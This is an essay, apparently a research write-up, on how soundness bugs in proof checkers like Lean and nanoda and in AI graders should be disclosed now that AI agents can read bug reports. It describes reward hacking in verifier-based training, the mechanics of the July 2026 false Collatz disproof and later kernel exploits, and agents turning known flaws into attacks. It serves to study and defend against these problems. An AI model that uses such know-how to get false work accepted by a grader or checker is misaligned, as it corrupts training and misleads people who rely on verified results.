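# Disclosing flaws in proof checkers and graders when AI agents can read the bug reports

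## Checkers, graders and the rules for reporting their flaws

A verifier is a program that decides whether a piece of work counts as correct. Proof checkers do this for formal mathematics, and graders do it for the answers, code and actions that AI systems produce in tests and in training. Verifiers have bugs, and some of these bugs make them accept incorrect work. People who find one have usually posted it on a public web page, where volunteers can confirm it and help fix it. AI agents (language models that use tools such as a web browser and a command line to carry out multi-step tasks) can read the same page, and a description of the bug may be all they need to exploit it. Maintainers and researchers now disagree about who should be told about such bugs, and when.

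### Proof assistants and their kernels

A formal proof is a mathematical proof in which every step follows from explicit rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the work on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns sphere packing, at about 20 work-years. In 2026 AI systems began to write formal proofs in bulk. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which its system generated in 11 days. Nobody will read all of those lines, so belief in the result depends on the program that checked them.

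Only a small part of Lean does that checking. A user, human or AI, writes a proof with the help of tactics, commands that search for the next steps automatically. Lean translates the result into a proof term, a long expression in a small, rigid core language, and passes it to the kernel. The kernel works out which statement the term proves and compares it with the statement the user claimed. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, explains that tactics can be arbitrarily complicated or buggy because the kernel should reject any bad term they produce. But no later step in Lean would catch a mistake in the kernel itself. Users who want a second check can export the proof terms to a file and run an external checker on it, a separately written program such as nanoda.

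The same guide sets the standard a kernel has to meet. If the operator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, no input file should lead the checker to accept a proof of False. False is the statement that has no proof, and any contradiction proves it. A proof of False matters because every other statement follows from it. Suppose someone has proved both a statement P and its negation. From P it follows that "P or Q" holds for any Q, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Since P is also refuted, Q must hold. Lean's logic includes the step from False to any statement as a single rule. The Lean (2026) release note for the kernel bug behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture accordingly warned of "a proof of False, or any other theorem". Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concedes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant he co-created, and in many others.

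A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a verifier accept something false or wrong. Lean's developers use the phrase more narrowly, for flaws in the kernel, but much can go wrong outside the kernel. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) showed that two lines of code are enough to make Lean treat addition as multiplication and then display a proof that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel worked correctly, but the statement no longer meant what a reader would think. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited a fault in Lean's string-slicing code to get check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm stressed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that this was not a kernel soundness issue, though the distinction would have mattered little to anyone who had relied on the check marks.

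Even a perfect kernel does not guarantee that the statement proved is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The error is in the statement, so repairing the checker would not remove it. Lean's current manual distinguishes "honest" proof attempts from "malicious" ones. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and advises putting them through its strictest checks.

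### Graders and automatic rewards

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as "logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance". A grader may be code, a language model acting as judge, or a human. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, has a code-based grader. The agent receives a bug report from a real Python project, and its repair passes if the failing tests now succeed and the others still do. These tests can miss errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed even though it was known to be wrong. Judge models can be worse, and some have approved a response that was just a single colon.

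Graders also drive training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a problem and produces a group of answers, and a verifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then computes for each answer

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

and adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If the verifier accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the point with the training objective itself, which is the average probability of acceptance and so is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. When a model's score rises because it exploits the grader instead of doing the task, researchers speak of reward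 hacking. A proof checker can fill the grader's place in this loop, and does when companies train models to prove theorems.

Verifiers also reject good work. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. False rejections slow training somewhat, and in one of the surveyed studies, repairing them raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. But they lead nobody to believe anything false, and the author of a good proof has reason to complain when it is rejected, while nobody complains about a wrongly accepted one. Rute's wish list for a better Lean checker therefore allows a few false rejections but no false acceptances.

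How often a verifier wrongly accepts an answer matters less than whether a model can trigger the error at will. Random errors do little damage. When experimenters reversed one model's rewards on 40% of questions, it still scored 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. In another experiment, researchers planted a flaw that rewarded the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A good bug report gives the shortest steps for reproducing a fault, and those steps turn an occasional error into one a model can trigger every time.

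### The vocabulary of disclosure

Most open-source projects keep a public tracker where anyone can read bug reports and proposed fixes. A proposed fix often reveals the flaw as clearly as the report does.

Full disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Users and attackers both learn of the flaw as early as possible.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers about the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or on an agreed date. One common convention is to publish after 90 days. The agreed period of silence is called the embargo. It binds the finder and everyone told about the flaw, who may include companies that distribute the software and need time to prepare updates.

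A CVE is a numbered entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the international register of publicly known security flaws. Administrators and automatic scanners use the number to match a warning to the software versions in use.

Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a case that followed these steps. Their AI auditing tool found a soundness bug in a library for OpenVM, software that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The bug let a dishonest party forge one type of equation that the proofs rely on. Human colleagues confirmed the bug and reported it to the OpenVM team, which fixed it in version 1.6.0. The flaw became CVE-2026-46669, and the write-up followed. Proof assistants have no comparable established practice. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is a post in which two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on whether a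 false AI-written proof will fool expert reviewers for 48 hours. It also calls for soundness bugs in proof assistants to receive CVEs.

### What sets a verifier flaw apart

*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes ordinary vulnerabilities. Microsoft researchers sent 59 reports to the maintainers of Linux, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes, and they built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a machine. (The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system and is unrelated to proof kernels.) Such vulnerabilities can harm whoever owns or uses the machine, and an update fixes them.

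A flaw in a verifier harms whoever relies on its verdict, and that person may never have run the software. Rute lists evaluations of AI agents, student grading, competitions and cash bounties for proofs among the uses that need a trustworthy checker. Mathematicians also need one when they build on a theorem because it was "checked in Lean". There are now many such theorems. According to the Xena post, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code. A maintainer therefore can't warn everyone at risk by notifying only those who installed the program.

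Updating a checker also doesn't correct the verdicts it has already given. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that could let a tactic named "apply?" report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI theorem prover, to that bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) rechecked its own successes by having Lean list the axioms each theorem depended on, and excluded theorems that relied on the placeholder Lean inserts for a missing proof. That removed 4 proofs from the count at a search budget of 32 and 8 at a budget of 128.

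Formal proofs are easy to recheck in principle. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one newer kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main library, in about 100 seconds. He adds that one project, a formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, already exceeds 50 million lines, and that the current approach to external checking does not scale to that size. A training run has no equivalent of rechecking. The model keeps the habits it learned from a flawed grader, and models trained on its output may pick them up. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of further training, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without those examples also learned to hack, though their performance only stalled,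 so the evidence for inheritance is suggestive but small.

The party that gains from an exploit also differs. An intruder on a Linux machine wants something from it. When a model exploits a checker during training, its score rises and the algorithm reinforces the exploit, though no person intended an attack. A developer known as GasStationManager, who wrote a stricter checker for Lean, wrote in the discussion of Rute's proposal that "the proof checker defines the reward function". The company that trains the model is partly a victim, because its model is worse than it believes, and partly a beneficiary, if the same flaw inflates a published benchmark result. The two bettors worry about the consequences, since a model that has learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and a laboratory's monitors could probably fool many people.

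### How a report reaches a model

A written report can get to a model by four routes. The likely delays follow from how each one works; they are not measurements.

An agent with web access may find the report during a task, perhaps while looking up an error message from the checker. If it opens the tracker directly, it can read the report within minutes of posting. A search engine may take hours or days longer to index the report. An agent without internet access can't find the report this way.

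A user may paste the report into a prompt or link to it. An agent can then learn of the flaw as soon as one interested person notices it, and a pasted report requires no web access. A private report can also reach an agent this way if someone inside the embargo asks a model for help with the fix.

Agents that work in teams share notes through messages, common files or code repositories. Once one agent has a bug report, the others can have it within seconds or minutes, and deleting the original page does not delete their notes.

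The slowest way for a report to reach a model is through training data. A developer collects web text that includes the report and trains a later model on it. That usually takes months, and by then a fix has normally been out for a while. The danger then is in pinned versions, old releases that a benchmark or training pipeline keeps using so that its results stay comparable. Testing offline doesn't help, because the information is already in the model.

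It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model used a bug report. The false Collatz disproof also got past nanoda because of a separate bug that another user had recently reported. Ramana Kumar, who published the disproof, thinks the timing was probably a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If it had, the report more likely came from web search or a prompt than from training data, because the fix was so recent.

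A model can also find a flaw by trial and error, without a bug report or access to the verifier's source code, if it receives repeated rewards. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested this on small verifiers with deliberate bugs. A search through a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for structured commands to software tools, and within four attempts in every trial. Real verifiers are harder to exploit, but Rute thinks the model in the DeepSeek case also found a bug this way, by trying enormous numbers of proofs, and then learned to repeat the exploit. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, remarked in the same discussion that it was odd the model had not gone on to use the trick everywhere.

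The flaws a model finds by trial and error depend on what it already tends to write. The survey's planted flaws did the most damage when the trigger was common in the model's own output, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends that audits check whether the wrong answers a verifier accepts are ones the model already gives across many problems. Keeping a report private does little to protect a grader that accepts a common wrong answer, because the model will find the flaw during training anyway. A report helps a model most when the exploit requires an unusual construction that the model would almost never produce by chance, as exploits of flaws deep in a proof kernel often do.

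## The false Collatz disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. People have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century, and extensive computer searches have found no exception. In July 2026, a Lean file appeared containing a purported disproof. The official kernel and nanoda both accepted the file, but the proof was wrong.

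### From the exploit to the fix

The first event involved only nanoda. Jeremy Chen reported a bug in it around 21 July, and the project fixed the bug at about the same time.

On 22 July Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug in the official kernel, issue #14484 on their tracker. In the Lean (2026) release note they credit Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The discovery shows that models could already help find kernel soundness bugs that month, although the Collatz file did not use this one.

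On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a repository with the "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. The usual quick checks found no problems. The file contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean listed no axioms behind the theorem.

Kumar's publication does not fit any standard category of disclosure well. As in full disclosure, everyone had access to a working exploit from the first day. But it took the form of a theorem, and readers had to work out which part of Lean had failed. For three days, anyone could copy or adapt the file, while the maintainers had no report in the tracker that they could act on. However, a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was bound to attract people who could find the flaw.

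Kiran Gopinathan did so on 28 July. He reduced the file to a small proof of False and posted it as issue #14576. The short proof saved the maintainers from working through an argument about Collatz sequences, but it also gave attackers something they could attach to any theorem. De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on the kernel at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, reviewed it and suggested improvements. The release note for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, is dated the same day.

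De Moura published a postmortem on 1 August. The next day, security researcher Jonathan Brossard sent an advisory to oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes de Moura predicting more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

### One file, two unrelated bugs

Lean users define new kinds of object as inductive types by listing the ways to build them. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by a shorter list. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" contains "list of trees". To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of the list type made for trees, and checks that copy.

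Many types also take parameters. In "list of numbers", the parameter is "numbers". Programmers call a parameter phantom when nothing stored in the type mentions it. When the official kernel generated its auxiliary copy, it dropped whatever the user had written for a phantom parameter, because the copy had no use for it. The kernel then checked the copy but did not check the dropped expression. If that expression was nonsense, the kernel would accept a definition it should have rejected. A determined user could use such a definition to prove False.

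Nanoda did check the expression in the blank, but it had its own bug in how it handled projections. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structured object, such as the first coordinate of a pair. Each projection includes the name of the type it is meant for. Nanoda did not verify that name, so it could accept an expression that treated an object of one type as if it belonged to another.

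One of the two programs would have rejected a file that exploited only one of the bugs. Nanoda would have rejected most kinds of nonsense in the phantom parameter, which the official kernel did not check. The official kernel would have rejected a mislabelled projection in an ordinary position, even though nanoda would have accepted it. Kumar's file passed both programs because it put a mislabelled projection in the phantom parameter, where the official kernel never checked it and the old nanoda missed the error.

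Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the kernel bug because Lean's front end, which reads what users type, checks those arguments itself. The exploit needed metaprogramming, in which a program running inside Lean passes a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but De Moura called the idea misguided, since an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, and a kernel whose safety depends on other components working correctly no longer serves its purpose.

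The kernel bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator blocks many cruder tricks by rechecking an exported copy of a proof, away from the program that produced it, but the exported copy still contained the malformed definition. Lean's developers therefore told anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update the checker nanoda as well as Lean. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. His unfinished proof that lean4lean is correct did not yet cover inductive types.

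On 30 July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared such checkers to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that fails when the first car does. He also objected to having nested inductive types in the kernel at all. Isabelle builds them outside its kernel from more basic principles, so a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction.

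De Moura thought the episode supported independent checking, since the exploit needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He has the better case on the facts of this file, provided that both programs are current, a condition he states himself. The nanoda copy that passed the disproof was a week old. The fixed version had been available for about four days when Kumar published, and it should have rejected the file.

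Gopinathan's reduced example is now a public test for Lean checkers. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists results for 19 programs. Fifteen reject the false proof, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, but version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it. Anyone whose benchmark or training pipeline pins a version that old is as exposed as Lean users were in July, and the test page links to the exploit's source.

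### Whether the model had read the nanoda report

About four days separated the nanoda fix from a file that exploited the same bug. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't be sure. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find this kind of bug had only just become available. If so, that would explain why Chen's report and Kumar's file came so close together, even if neither influenced the other.

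The kernel half of the exploit can't have come from a bug report, because nobody had posted that bug before 28 July. The model, or Kumar working with it, found an unknown soundness flaw in the official kernel. A model capable of that could plausibly have found the missing name check in nanoda too. But it could also have looked that bug up, since an agent that could already exploit the official kernel and still had to get past nanoda would have had good reason to check nanoda's recent fixes.

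A log of Kumar's sessions would be the best evidence, but de Moura's postmortem does not include one. The log would show whether the agent opened nanoda's tracker or commit history, or received the report in a search result, and when the idea of using a mislabelled projection first came up. If that was before Chen's report, the report can't have been the source of the idea. The age of the nanoda copy is also a clue. The copy may be old only because it was downloaded at the start of the project and never updated. But an agent that deliberately went back to the last version before the fix would have had to know what the fix was for.

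Without a log, researchers could rerun the task with the same model, the versions of Lean and nanoda from before 21 July, and no internet access. They would include the text of the nanoda report in half of the runs and count how often the model found a proof that both programs accepted. Similar success rates with and without the report would favour Breitner, and so would failure by models a few months older. If the model succeeded only with the report, Kumar's worry would be much more plausible. Even then, the experiment would show only what the model can do, which is weaker than evidence of what it did in July.

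If Breitner is right, bugs of this kind should have turned up in several places at about the same time, including places with no recent report to copy from. Hulin's find fits this prediction, and it came before the Collatz repository. The later finds also fit, including the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits found while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6, but they are weaker evidence because many more people were looking after 28 July. It would help to know how Chen found the nanoda bug, because if a model found it for him, the common cause would be close to established.

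Breitner's explanation is more likely on present evidence, mainly because the model's part in the kernel bug already shows the ability his explanation assumes. If the model did use the nanoda report, a public description of a fixed bug helped produce an exploit within days, and the people at risk were those who had not yet updated. Otherwise, keeping the report private would have achieved nothing.

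### The advisory and the register of security flaws

Brossard's advisory brought the case to people who deal with ordinary software vulnerabilities. It included code for his own proof that 0 = 1, which used no axioms and which Lean 4.31.0 accepted at its strictest kernel setting. He compared the bug to a software supply-chain attack, since a malicious package could corrupt the proofs of a project that imports it. He also pointed to Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, which requires mathematical proof at its highest level. A certificate that relied on Lean would need its proofs rechecked on a repaired kernel, but he raised this as a hypothetical and named no such certified product.

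His complaint about procedure was that the Lean project had no SECURITY.md, the file in which open-source projects usually explain how to report a vulnerability, and had not turned on GitHub's form for private reports. Anyone who found a flaw had no published way to report it privately. Little seems to have changed since. In his October post on Lean's new kernels, de Moura asks users to write to the FRO's general contact address if two kernels disagree about a proof, which is often the first sign of a soundness bug. That address is a private channel of sorts, but the post doesn't mention a security policy, who reads the messages, or how long a reporter should stay silent.

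The advisory was also wrong, or at least at odds with Lean's own records, about which versions had the bug. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix and advised installing a nightly build, an automatic daily snapshot of unfinished software. Lean's release note dates the stable fix, version 4.32.2, to 28 July, and de Moura had announced on 1 August that patch releases were out. Brossard also gave 4.31.0 as the last affected version, although 4.32.1 was already out when Kumar published. Someone running 4.32.1 could have concluded from the advisory that the bug did not affect them.

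Brossard asked for a CVE, and VulnCheck, a company authorised to assign the numbers, reserved one on 10 August. The entry, CVE-2026-72844, appeared on 20 August, 23 days after the fix. As reproduced in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), it matches Lean's account of the affected versions, which are everything before 4.32.2 and also 4.33.0-rc1, a trial version of the next release. A higher version number therefore did not guarantee the fix. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* makes this unclear again by listing "<= 4.33.0-rc1" as a separate affected range, which, read literally, includes the repaired 4.32.2.

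The entry's title is also misleading. It names the mismatched projection, which, by de Moura's account, nanoda failed to catch. According to Lean's test page, the projection is "merely the payload", and the flaw is the unchecked parameter that carried it. Someone who tested a new checker only for mismatched projections could miss that flaw.

Brossard rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10, or high, and VulnCheck rated it 6.8, or medium. The numbers are not quite comparable because they come from different versions of the scoring system. The more important difference is that Brossard counted damage to outside systems that rely on Lean's proofs, while VulnCheck entered none and so scored the bug as if it harmed only the installation that ran it. For most people who depend on a proof checker, the harm lies in the damage to those outside systems.

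Hulin's bug received its own number, CVE-2026-72711, on 24 August, about a month after its repair. The kernel had failed to check that certain definitions were self-contained. A definition could refer to a temporary assumption that no longer existed, and the kernel would treat its stored record of that assumption as proved. Lean's developers considered the bug minor because comparator was unaffected and the exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, where a malicious program has more direct methods available. VulnCheck gave it the same 6.8 score as the Collatz bug, with identical values for every component, even though only the Collatz bug defeated the recommended check.

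The records also differ on which version fixed Hulin's bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), an entry in a database that automatic scanners use, names 4.32.2 as the fix and lists 4.32.1 as affected, although Lean's developers had released 4.32.1 specifically to fix the bug. The error is harmless in practice because users needed 4.32.2 for the Collatz bug anyway.

In November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026) reported to system administrators that exploit code for Hulin's bug was public, but that no source had reported an attack. It put the estimated chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.1% and said users could upgrade "when convenient". Such assessments draw on lists of known attacks and on sensors that record hostile network traffic, neither of which would include a false proof submitted to a benchmark or rewarded in a training run. The 0.1% estimate may be right for ordinary intrusions,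 but it is very little evidence about misuse by a model trying to get a proof accepted.

### The bugs that followed

After the disproof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had led to six fixes. The notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, class three of the six as repairs of soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one (Lean 2026). The other two corrected mistakes that had no known use in proving anything false. One soundness bug was a simple name clash, in which a user could give a definition a name of the kind that the kernel reserves for its own auxiliary types. A proof that exploited another of the soundness bugs could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker.

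According to de Moura, Nanoda caught every one of these bugs. So within two days of his post, Paulson had the kind of example he had said he lacked, although these exploits came from a deliberate search and nobody had tried to pass them off as real proofs.

Arthur Adjedj, commenting on the proposed public fix for the Collatz bug, described a related case that it did not cover. The fix made the kernel check that the phantom argument was well formed, but the kernel could still accept an argument that the rules for inductive types should forbid there. Lean's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* records that nobody has derived False from his example and leaves open whether a checker should reject it, but the developers decided that their own checker would.

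A second postmortem followed on 24 August. De Moura's October post links to it, and its URL includes the words "kernel soundness bug hunt". It probably covers the three further ways to prove False that Lean (2026) describes in the notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September. Selsam reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models. Each needs a specially built input, so none threatens people who check only their own work.

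One flaw came from a shortcut in how the kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test is cautious, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel put confirmed pairs into groups and treated everything in a group as equal. The result of one check could then depend on which checks had run before, and a crafted file exploited this to prove False. An OpenAI agent then built two distinct exploits from the issue, and nanoda caught both. This is a direct, if small, observation of an agent turning a known kernel flaw into working attacks. The release note omits how long this took and what information the agent started with.

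Another flaw was in Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push the count past its maximum, corrupt the object and eventually make the official kernel accept a proof of False. Kernels that do not run on Lean's runtime were safe.

The remaining route is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a second checker. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must never be possible to store data in a proof and read it back. If someone could store "yes" in one proof and "no" in another proof of the same proposition, and then read the values back, yes would equal no. The kernel therefore blocks the extraction of data from proofs. In some contrived cases, however, it could not determine whether something was a proposition and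 treated it as though it were not one. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* lists version 4.33.0 among those that accepted such an exploit, so the flaw had survived all the repairs that followed the Collatz file.

Selsam also produced a variant that recovers the data by a different operation. According to Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"*, a checker that blocked only the first way of reading the data would have accepted the variant. The developers repaired the test for propositions itself, which stops both.

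Nanoda also accepted the original false proof. The Collatz file had needed a separate bug in each program, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. In this case both programs apparently had the same bug, so updating nanoda would not have helped until someone had found it.

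## The case for reporting in the open

The last of those exploits, which both nanoda and the official kernel accepted, mattered to everyone who maintains or relies on a Lean checker, and nobody has a complete list of those people. Supporters of open reporting therefore want whoever finds a flaw to post it publicly at once, because anyone may be relying on a wrong verdict or able to help with the repair.

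### How proof assistants have handled their bugs

In a March 2026 essay, de Moura argued that Lean earns trust because people continuously test it in the open, and he said that fixes arrive within 24 hours. On this view, soundness bugs are normal, and users should worry instead about a checker that few people try to break, or one whose maintainers respond slowly when someone breaks it.

Lean's users were already reporting flaws in the open in January. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) posted a short file on Lean's public forum that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and got past SafeVerify, GasStationManager's stricter checker. The file made Lean treat the memory holding a negative number as a natural number. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers then gave contradictory answers about the malformed number, which was neither greater than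 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. Comparator first writes a proof out as text, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary 4,294,967,296 and removed the contradiction, so it rejected the file.

Hanson pointed out in the same post that someone could in principle have used the exploit to claim bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that pays for formal proofs. He named the people responsible for SafeVerify and the marketplace so that they would see the post, but he did not write to them privately first. GasStationManager thanked him and pushed a fix five and a half hours later. SafeVerify was supposed to ban definitions marked "unsafe", but it checked for them only after another step had dropped them. The fix moved the check before that step.

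The public discussion also improved SafeVerify's rules. Rute asked why it banned "partial" definitions, which need not terminate, since people have good reasons to use them when writing tactics. GasStationManager made the ban optional within six hours. Earlier in the thread, Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, had explained that Hanson's exploit was one example of a much larger weakness: SafeVerify loads Lean's compiled files straight into memory, and an attacker can handwrite a file that contains malformed objects. Böving thought the only consistent defence was not to load those files. Readers of the thread learned to avoid tools that load them when checking untrusted proofs, which is more useful than learning about a single fix.

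Attackers could learn from the thread too. In it, Böving guessed that someone could build an expression with a false hash code, the short fingerprint that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. The exploit in Brossard's August advisory used a different trick, which relied partly on two expressions whose hash codes collided. Nothing suggests that Brossard took the idea from the thread, but the thread did point towards a part of the kernel worth attacking.

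The stakes in January were low. Vadim Fomin, who runs the marketplace, explained that it used play money because he wasn't confident it was robust. His reply came almost 14 hours after Hanson's post. If the bounties had been real money, somebody could have collected them in that time.

Rocq, a proof assistant called Coq until 2025, is more open still. Its developers keep a public list of critical bugs, including ones they have not fixed. The copy released with version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs under its main headings and six unfixed ones. An entry typically gives the faulty component, the affected releases, who found the bug, the estimated risk, and whether coqchk, Rocq's standalone checker, has the same bug. Many entries link to a working exploit, and for some of the unfixed bugs that exploit still worked when the list was released.

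### Valsorda's argument

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, uses ordinary software to make the case for reporting in the open. He says open-source maintainers generally treat a bug report as a gift that they may use or ignore. For years he taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports were the exception, because maintainers had to answer them quickly, keep the reporter informed and give credit.

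Maintainers owed the reporter something in return for two benefits. The reporter had found a serious flaw, which few people could do, and had kept quiet about it, which gave the maintainers time to release a fix before attackers could exploit the flaw. Both benefits mattered because maintainers have a duty to protect their users.

Valsorda thinks neither benefit matters much now. Language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them as easily as outsiders can. The hard part is now triage, working out which of the many suspected flaws are real. Outsiders can't help much with that, because their reports take about as much work to sort through as a model's output. Keeping a report confidential also gives maintainers less time to fix a flaw than it once did, because attackers can look for the flaw with their own models. He concludes that maintainers should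 focus on triage, quick repairs and prevention.

He was uncomfortable with this conclusion. A few days earlier, he had argued that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were going too far by closing their vulnerability reporting channels for a month. By the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer defend the view that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

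The essay argues that private reports no longer deserve special treatment. It doesn't call for publishing exploits, and someone could agree with it and still prefer to report privately. The argument for working in public comes from Linux.

### The Linux view that bugs are bugs

Linux developers have long held that they should fix security bugs like any other bug. Almost any mistake in an operating system might help an attacker, so they see little point in sorting the dangerous ones from the rest. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's current reporting rules, adds that closed discussions tend to produce worse fixes. A small group may overlook a legitimate use that the fix breaks, and it can test on fewer machines. The argument over "partial" definitions in SafeVerify is a small example of what a wider group notices.

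AI has pushed the project further in this direction. The rules now require anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the private security list, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People could not see what others had reported there, and maintainers spent their time telling them that a fix already existed. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes similar advice from Jacob Bachmeyer on the oss-security list, which was to assume that anyone else who asks a model a similar question will get a similar result.

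Even so, the Linux kernel rules limit disclosure. Anyone who publicly reports an AI-found bug must not post the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug) but should offer it to the maintainers privately. Reporters should use the private list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, or when they are unsure whether a flaw qualifies. Once a fix is ready, the developers may hold it back for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

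Linux developers traditionally fix security flaws in public without labeling them as such, hoping that attackers will overlook the fixes among thousands of other changes. Hiding a fix this way is harder now that a model can read every change, and it failed for one Linux fix in 2026. It would work even less well for a proof kernel, because the program is small, few people have a reason to change it, and a new check in its code is an obvious clue to the flaw. Lean's developers instead label soundness fixes in their release notes.

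### What a public report gives a verifier's users

Users of a repaired checker still need to know which earlier verdicts to doubt. One entry on Coq's list describes a bug in versions 8.11.0 to 8.18.0 that let the checker treat certain built-in operations as equal to anything. The developers rate the risk as high for a development that declares such an operation inside a module type (a kind of interface) and low for any other. A user can search old files for that pattern in minutes. Users also learn from the entry that rechecking with the old coqchk is useless, because it had the same bug.

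Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 serve the same purpose by stating whether each soundness bug affected people who used comparator. People running a benchmark that had always used comparator could ignore the name clash, but would have to recheck their results for a bug in how the kernel recognised propositions. They can make these decisions only if someone publishes enough detail to distinguish the two bugs.

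An embargo would postpone this rechecking. Until it ended, other people would keep citing theorems and comparing benchmark scores that the maintainers already had reason to doubt. The delay does little harm if it lasts a week and nobody has exploited the flaw, but it does more if a false result is already circulating, because people may build on that result before they hear about the problem.

Public reports also reach people who maintain other checkers. Lean4lean contained a copy of the kernel's mistake in the Collatz case, and its author needed the details to find it in his code. Böving suspected that someone could attack the kernel of another proof assistant, Rocq, with malformed objects much as Hanson had attacked Lean's, because both kernels depend on receiving well-formed objects. A Lean maintainer arranging an embargo might not think to include Rocq's developers.

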